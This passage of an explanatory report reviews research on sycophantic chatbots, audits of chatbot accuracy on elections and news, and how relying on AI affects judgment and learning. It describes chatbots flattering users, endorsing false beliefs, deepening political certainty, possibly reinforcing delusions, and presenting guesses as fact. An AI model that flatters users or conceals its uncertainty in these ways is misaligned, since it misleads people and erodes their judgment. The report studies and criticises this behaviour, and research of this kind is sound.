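It is also hard to say what the right response would have been. The imagined conflicts came from cases in which the forum had blamed the writer, so it makes sense to treat growing certainty as an error. In the live conversations, some participants may have been in the right, and an apology was not necessarily the better outcome for them. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later reconciled. All participants were English-speaking Americans, and Reddit users' verdicts reflect the norms of one community, although the team got similar results when it used other people's judgments as the standard.

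*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but says that questions of method and interpretation remain. It calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preferences, and Shapira and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theory.

Other researchers have included a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a flattering chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side. Two of its five studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user. Over time, flattery made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. Someone used to constant agreement may find a friend's doubts tiring, even if the friend is no more critical than before.

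### Stronger opinions and more certainty

Sycophancy can affect political opinions as well as private quarrels. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants in the first discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o, and those in the second discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

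Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that chatbots told to validate their users made people's political views more extreme and more certain than ordinary chatbots or a control condition did. The ordinary chatbots were not told to criticise anyone, so this comparison avoids the problem with the quarrel experiments. People who talked to the validating chatbots also rated themselves higher on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Participants enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less inclined to use them again.

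Becoming more certain without new evidence damages calibration, whether or not the opinion is right. Someone who is 70% sure that a gun law would save lives learns nothing about the law from hearing only that they have reasoned well, so the praise doesn't justify becoming 85% sure.

The experiments show what happens when a chatbot flatters its users' politics, but they don't measure how often chatbots do this by default. In Burn-Murdoch's analysis, the major chatbots instead nudged political conversations away from the extremes. Both findings could be right if chatbots usually give balanced answers about policy but approve of what their users do in private life. Chatbots may also be more validating when users ask for help defending their views.

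### Reinforced delusions

Small amounts of flattery may add up over long conversations. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model of "delusional spiraling". For example, a user suggests a secret pattern in stock market data, and the chatbot agrees. The user grows more confident and proposes a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees again. In the model, this can happen even to a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally on new evidence.

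Sound reasoning can still make a user overconfident if the user wrongly assumes that the chatbot's agreement is evidence. Suppose the user starts out 20% sure that the pattern is real, which is odds of 1 to 4, and believes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a real pattern as with an imaginary one. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so after four agreements the odds are 16 to 4, and the user is 80% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still be only 20% sure. Users can easily make this mistake, given how many participants called a flattering chatbot objective.

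The theory shows that such spirals are possible but not how common they are. Most of the public evidence consists of individual cases. Cheng and colleagues cite reports linking sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These include a June 2025 New York Times article about people whose conversations sent them "spiraling" and an August 2025 CNN report on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

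Such cases deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't establish how often chatbots cause harm. A lawsuit presents one side's allegations. So many people use chatbots that many of those who develop delusions for other reasons will also have talked to one, and someone already losing touch with reality may use chatbots more. A delusion could also lead someone to a chatbot whose agreement then strengthens the delusion. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to induce delusions in volunteers.

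A risk that is tiny for each person can still matter at this scale. If chatbots seriously worsened the delusions of one in a million of their 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1,200 people a week. An experiment with a few thousand participants would almost certainly miss an effect that rare.

### Whether newer models flatter less

It is not yet clear whether newer models are less likely to agree with users' false claims, partly because studies use different tests. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o accepted far fewer false claims than the older GPT-3.5. That suggests progress, but all the models in the study were out of date by the time it appeared in 2026. The UNESCO and UCL researchers tested 15 leading models that year and found that all of them could be persuaded to abandon correct answers. Nobody gave GPT-3.5 the same climate test, so we can't tell whether the newer models would have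 done better on it.

The results for social sycophancy are also ageing, since GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models that Cheng and colleagues tested are several generations old. Their successors may approve of users less often, but greater ability alone doesn't guarantee this. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size.

How much sycophancy researchers find also depends on how they count it. Counting only explicit endorsements would miss a model that says "I can see why you did that" and then changes the subject. *Pander Score* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of how far a model defers to its user, which could detect such partial agreement.

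### What reduces sycophancy

Developers can try to remove the bias during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In Ruth's case, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' preference for the agreeing answer, so its odds after training would be

exp((0.405 − 0.405) / 0.1) = 1 to 1.

The chatbot would still agree with Ruth half the time, as it did before training, because the penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. A larger penalty would reduce agreement further, but would also move the model further from what the raters wanted in other respects.

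The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong. Both are fairly easy for a trivia question but hard for a quarrel between neighbours. A detector may miss an answer that supports the user by choosing convenient facts, and a model trained against it may learn to write such answers. Earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman found that such penalties reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't yet tested whether it preserves the other benefits of training. They also see a case for relying less on human ratings and more on written rules or feedback from other models.

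Developers may need to be careful about warmth as well. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs than the originals did. This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that tone made no difference to how much people were influenced. They kept the content of the advice the same in both tones, while the training for warmth in the Oxford experiment changed what the models said.

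Users can check a doubtful answer in a new conversation. When the Arizona team gave models their own false replies in a fresh chat, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four, but four replies are too few to judge it by. A new conversation removes the pressure of the earlier one, as long as the user doesn't reveal which answer they hope for.

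A new conversation is less help in a personal dispute, because the user will probably tell the same one-sided story. Ruth could describe the disagreement as one between two neighbours, without saying which one she is, and ask what each might be worried about. The chatbot then couldn't side with her for being the user, but its only information about Omar would still come from her.

Warnings might help some people. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a few sentences about manipulation roughly halved the effect of political persuasion. But those participants were resisting a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and people have less reason to suspect one that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, because users prefer flattering chatbots. They suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release, and that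 developers judge their chatbots by how users fare over the long term as well as by their satisfaction at the end of a conversation.

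## How accurate chatbot answers are, and whether users notice errors

Chatbots can be wrong even when users have no opinion for them to agree with. In audits before the 2026 US midterms, roughly one in eight answers about voting rules was outdated or false, though some chatbots did far better than others. These errors are hard for users to catch because wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones and few people open the cited sources.

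### Where a wrong answer comes from

A model's training text may lack a fact or contain an old version of it. In 2025 a court ruled that Pennsylvania can't reject an otherwise valid mail-in ballot just because the voter misdated the envelope. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) asked six models about mistakes on Pennsylvania ballots, in English and Spanish. Every model gave the old rule in at least one language. All six could search the web, but outdated pages often stay online. Searching still helps, since only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete.

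A search can also turn up a bad source. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), found that ChatGPT had put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district. It had copied the mistake from myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it.

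Sometimes the chatbot seems to misread a good source. Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as Wyoming's candidates for the US Senate, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Claude had probably found their names in an accurate list and matched them with the wrong office.

A model can also guess and state the guess as fact. ChatGPT gave Missouri a Senate race in a year when it had none. De la Fuente and colleagues often saw definite answers to questions whose correct answer depended on the voter's circumstances. (The next section discusses why models so seldom say "I don't know".)

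Outsiders usually can't tell which of these caused a particular error, but comparing models helps. In Arizona, no model answered more than 70% of the questions accurately and completely, and the best scored only 23 points higher than the worst, which suggests that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available and at least one model could usually find and interpret it.

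### What recent audits found

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The problems included missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing, in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

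BBC/EBU found that, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), and the assistants tested are now more than a year old.

In a more recent audit, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Full Fact scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

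Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports mixed results. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions, such as those on asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies as current, or gave the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. Asking the same question every day also showed that some answers changed when the facts had not, which asking only once can't detect.

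Election questions are a good test of chatbot accuracy because most have an official answer. De la Fuente and colleagues tested the free versions of six models in June 2026, with 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or false. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. The team asked each question only once. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the models would probably have done better on the country as a whole.

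A second team reached a similar figure. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports an audit of seven platforms for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Claude's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

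Chatbots did much worse when they had to apply the facts to one address. Schaul and Duncan analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the US. The guides didn't name the congressional district in 48% of cases, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong. The share with the right district was therefore only

0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 41%.

ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually named no district at all.

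Chatbot answers are also less accurate outside English. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, 55% of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers, mostly because more of the Spanish answers left out important details. In Gardner's audit, chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. One possible cause is that chatbots rely heavily on English sources. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which tested six chatbots on BBC news from six regions, nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services publish in other languages.

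### Why error rates differ so much

Some audits report far higher failure rates. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots on politics, health, the economy and other news. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how models handled false claims circulating in the news.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
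|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Ordinary questions about voting | Outdated or false | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Ordinary questions about voting | Outdated, false or incomplete | 29% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Leading questions based on disputed election claims | Endorsing the claim | 1% |
| Gardner | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| NewsGuard | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
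| Forum AI | The midterm elections | Factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers in Forum AI's study contained a factual error. More than half of all answers therefore failed only because of their slant or sources. The 36% figure is still about three times the rate for voting rules, perhaps because election questions also cover candidates, polls and policies, and long answers can contain more errors.

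Accuracy also depends on the questions. NewsGuard's results suggest that adversarial questions, which are designed to mislead the chatbot, produce more errors than ordinary ones, but those of de la Fuente and colleagues don't. Their leading questions repeated claims about rigged voting machines and votes by noncitizens, and the models refuted 91% of them in English. These claims were years old, and journalists had already debunked many in detail. The models did worse on vaguer or less familiar claims. Five of the six failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina.

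Accuracy may therefore depend more on how much reliable material exists on a subject than on whether the question is a trap. This also explains how a model can refute a famous conspiracy theory and then get a registration deadline wrong. These rates don't measure how often a typical user gets a wrong answer, because no audit used a random sample of users' real questions. Most of the tests also stopped after one question, so they missed errors that appear when a user argues back.

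### Compared with a web search

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, which also makes mistakes. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the two on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. Researchers at NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

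The six chatbots clearly debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They were also less likely than search engines to leave a story completely unchallenged. If anything, the comparison favored the search engines, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with one accurate link passed, even if a user would have clicked on a different one.

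The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Still, 2.5 billion people use Google's AI Overviews each month, according to a Google figure cited in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

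The test covered only state propaganda, where a chatbot can help by pointing out that a story comes from state media. In the UK experiment described earlier, which tested general political knowledge, people learned as much from searching the web as from using a chatbot.

### Publishing material for chatbots to find

A chatbot that searches the web depends on what others have published. If nobody reliable has written about a subject, which researchers call a "data void", the few pages that mention it can determine the answer. A propagandist can use a data void by inventing a story, publishing it on many sites and waiting for someone to ask about it. In a July 2024 NewsGuard audit described in Lawfare, ten leading models repeated stories linked to a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. The models treated invented outlets such as the "Boston Times" as real local newspapers.

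By 2026 there was less evidence that this worked, at least on prominent subjects. In the NPR experiment, chatbots cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The bad sources may have caused these failures, or there may have been few good sources on those stories. De la Fuente and colleagues found no evidence of successful manipulation in the sources that models cited about voting. Government sites made up 60% of those citations and civic nonprofits about 25%.

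A government that controls its country's media can influence chatbots' answers without setting up fake sites. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about US midterm candidates and issues that 12 "pink slime" sites had recently covered. These are partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. According to Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), which quotes NewsGuard's analysts, 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. Chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the left-leaning sites also published far more.

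Gardner's figures look much less alarming. Partisan outlets made up 8.3% of citations even on questions built around attacks on candidates, all of them Democrats. Campaigns' own websites made up 4.6% of citations across all questions. But a share of citations is a different measure from a share of answers. The answers in that audit had about ten citations each. If 8.3% of citations were partisan and they were scattered at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

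1 − (1 − 0.083)^10 ≈ 58%.

The true share is probably lower, because partisan citations are likely to cluster in certain answers and "partisan outlets" is a broader category than pink slime. Even so, the two audits' results may be closer than they look from the headline numbers. The larger difference is in the questions, because NewsGuard chose subjects that the sites had covered. Its audit therefore shows what happens when a voter asks about one of those subjects, but it doesn't measure how often voters ask about them.

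A citation also doesn't prove that a site changed the answer. In NewsGuard's audit, 7.7% of answers cited only pink slime sites in their text, and influence is most likely in these cases. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between the kinds of sources a model cited and how accurate it was.

### Political lean

Researchers often measure a chatbot's politics by having it take a quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the Political Compass Test, which places people on two political dimensions, and a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts them into political types. Quizzes make it easy to compare chatbots with each other and with the public. But they require the chatbot to choose between fixed answers, which few users ask it to do. A chatbot with a left-wing score might also still give a balanced account of a tax proposal. The Financial Times analysis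 described at the start came closer to ordinary use because it measured which way chatbots nudged people in conversation. It found leans both left and right of centre.

The sources a chatbot cites can also slant its answers, independently of any bias in the model. If one party's supporters publish three times as many articles as the other's, a neutral search will find more of theirs. An answer that pleases one side isn't necessarily biased, since the evidence on a factual question may favour that side. To separate bias from accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers, including enough that each party's supporters tend to get wrong.

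### Whether users notice

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a friendly manner makes people trust false answers (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They asked 477 people to try out what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

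People who got the conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally assume machines lack human intuition, and a personable reply weakens that assumption. The reply also seems tailored to the person who asked.

The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some could click a button to see whether evidence supported it, some had to click the button before continuing, and the rest had no such tool. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, as nearly half of those with the choice did. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the compulsory check is the better test of whether checking itself makes people more careful.

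Every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. Most answers in everyday use are right, so a good tool would have to lower trust only in the wrong ones.

Most users don't seem to check much on their own. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even users who follow the links can't always confirm what they read. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources, though few of these claims were invented.

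Chatbots often put warnings where few people will see them. Meta AI treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a real magazine report, and the first caveat came in the sixth paragraph of its answer. In The Washington Post's test, the advice to check an official site often came below a long, partly wrong guide. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because "they overlook cues signalling errors".

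Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarise them. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better. The request doesn't suggest which answer the user wants, so it puts less pressure on the chatbot to change its answer than an objection would.

### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

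On X, users can ask Grok under a post whether the post is true, and everyone who reads the thread can see the reply. An accurate reply can therefore reach people who didn't ask, but a single wrong one can mislead a large audience.

In one set of the persuasion experiments, the AI fact-checker agreed closely with professionals, which is some evidence that an LLM can check facts. Grok 4.3 also did well in the election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, where it was the only model to refute the North Carolina claim about ballot harvesting. But the researchers accessed it through a service for developers, and the Grok that answers on X may have different instructions.

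Posts on X are often harder to check than policy claims, because many are about a photograph or video from the past few hours. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. Others misidentified footage said to come from Iran or Israel. The count doesn't give an error rate, but the window example shows that several chatbots can make the same mistake, so asking a second one isn't always a useful check.

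Some of the chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing articles by Full Fact's human fact-checkers that had not been available when people first asked. A chatbot on social media is therefore likely to be least reliable in the first hours after a false post appears, when readers have few other ways to check it.

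## What relying on AI answers does to judgment and learning

Chatbots can change how people think even when nobody is trying to persuade or flatter them. In experiments where an AI system gave mostly wrong answers, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and became much more confident. Students tend to learn less when they let AI do their work, but often learn more when they use it as a tutor. AI help also made people's ideas more alike in several experiments, though not in all.

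### Why chatbots seldom say "I don't know"

An LLM produces likely text whether or not its training covered the question, so developers have to teach it to decline. Many of the tests they use to compare models discourage declining. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers helps explain why models present guesses as facts.

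### When people stop saying it too

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes users less willing to decline to answer questions. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All participants could decline to answer, and some, chosen at random, also had access to answers from an LLM called Step 3.5 Flash.

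The team chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model's answers were almost always wrong. This avoids a common problem in research on reliance, which is that following good advice is sensible.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether mistakes cost money. In the paid versions, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

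| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment rule repeated at each question (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
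| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5%), although they answered more questions. Some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Results were similar whether people asked for the AI's answer or saw it automatically, as with the AI summaries above search results.

Only the 812-person experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence was about right on average. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and participants got 10% right. When money was at stake, confidence was still nearly twice as high with AI (73.5) as without it (37.7).

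People were more careful when money was at stake. They consulted the AI less often, and those with access to it got more questions right. In two of the three experiments, they also declined to answer more often, but still far less than people without AI. Answering so often lost them money. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, losing an average of half a cent.

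These experiments can't show whether access to AI makes people less accurate overall, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions the AI would get wrong. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, those models were often right on every question except the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. If people used a model that is usually right, answering instead of declining would mostly produce more right answers. The researchers didn't test whether people decline as rarely with such a model.

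### When following the AI pays off

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closer to measuring both sides of the balance by randomly varying whether the AI was right. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, people's accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the level without AI when the AI was right, and fell 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for any AI, one that was right a share *p* of the time would change people's accuracy by

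25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points.

The average gain is zero when the AI is right 37.5% of the time and 21 points when it is right 90% of the time. In the experiments, the AI was right half the time. People gained 5 points on average, but the AI also made them more confident when it had misled them.

The balance also depends on how often people follow the AI. Suppose someone would get 60% of a set of questions right alone, but copies the AI's answer on some of them and can't tell which of its answers are correct.

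| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy when copying half the answers | Person's accuracy when copying 90% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 87% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% | 33% |

Copying more helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts if it is less accurate, though being able to spot bad answers can offset that harm. If the same person followed 90% of the AI's right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, even an AI that was right just 40% of the time would leave them no worse off. This example treats every mistake as equally bad, but someone who admits to not knowing the dose of a medicine will probably ask a pharmacist, while someone who is confidently wrong may take the wrong dose.

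Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They are quoted in *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) as saying that it is "not inherently irrational", since it makes sense to defer somewhat to a system that outperforms its user.

People can also rely on AI too little. In two experiments reported in University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying ability and confidence, but made less use of it than they could have. Telling everyone to trust AI less would therefore be a mistake in some situations, although warnings can help when the AI is biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias in a medical context.

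### Better work without more learning

A student who does homework with a chatbot may hand in better work without learning anything. To measure learning, researchers have to test the student again without the chatbot.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial consisted of four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and the rest without AI.

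The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. Both versions used the same model, GPT-4, so the difference came from how they helped students.

Even a few minutes of AI help can lower people's performance once it is taken away. In the largest experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults practised fractions for part of a 15-minute session. Some of them had GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had practised alone. An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules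 for excluding participants may have left more people with weak maths in the AI group. The AI group also skipped more problems in the earlier experiment, but in the largest one the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

Most people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in motivation, although they had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

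### When an ordinary chatbot helps

Unrestricted access to AI doesn't always hurt learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Everyone then took a test without help.

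Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the test (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), and they wrote somewhat better essays than the other students without using AI, though these later differences could be due to chance. Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, which was more common among students with AI. Excluding students who later admitted to breaking the rules cut the immediate effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later.

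Unlike the overconfident people in the film experiments, these students didn't think they knew more than the others did. But students without AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

One likely reason for the gain is that most students asked ChatGPT to explain things. Of those who used it, 61% only asked for explanations, 27% also had it do some of the work, and 9% only had it do the work. This last group submitted much better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. The group had only about six students, so this is weak evidence by itself.

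The time limit probably mattered too. Students could not leave early, so any time AI saved them on writing could go into reading and searching. At home, they might spend that time on something else.

### What separates tutoring from outsourcing

Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests when something pushed them to think for themselves, such as a tutor that withheld answers, a structured series of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in guidance than from ChatGPT. In the sixth, students who received written advice on good use pasted in fewer questions but did no better on exams.

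A teacher can also decide how pupils use the tool. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms built about two maths lessons a week around Gemini's tutoring mode. They introduced the topic, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%.

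Pupils in these classrooms improved by 0.26 SD more than those who had ordinary lessons (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). An outside organisation wrote and scored the tests, which is reassuring because Google makes Gemini. But the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the pair work and discussions. Stronger pupils also gained more. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would have gained an estimated 0.45 SD, compared with 0.06 SD for one who started the same distance below.

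AI tutors have also done well compared with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at UK secondary schools, in which a Google model drafted messages that expert tutors could revise before sending. Pupils who received these messages solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors without human supervision and found that they taught students as much as human tutors did for the GRE, a graduate school entrance test.

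Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials and found that access to AI improved students' results on unaided tests by an average of 0.19 SD. This gain is useful but far smaller than one widely shared estimate of 0.867 SD. The journal retracted the analysis behind that estimate because its data did not support its conclusions, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

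### Longer-term evidence and surveys

Most randomised experiments follow people only briefly. Marcoccia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured effects within a single session, Contractor and Reyes followed students for a week, and the trial in Sierra Leone lasted about two months. These studies are too short to show how years of using AI affect someone's judgment or skills.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for up to 30 months. They did not assign students to use AI, but compared how students' scores changed after they started using it with the scores of students who never did. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. Scores eventually fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and by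 18% on the college entrance exam.

About 80% of the students who used AI finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that AI had probably done it for them. The losses were concentrated among these students. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam marks to them.

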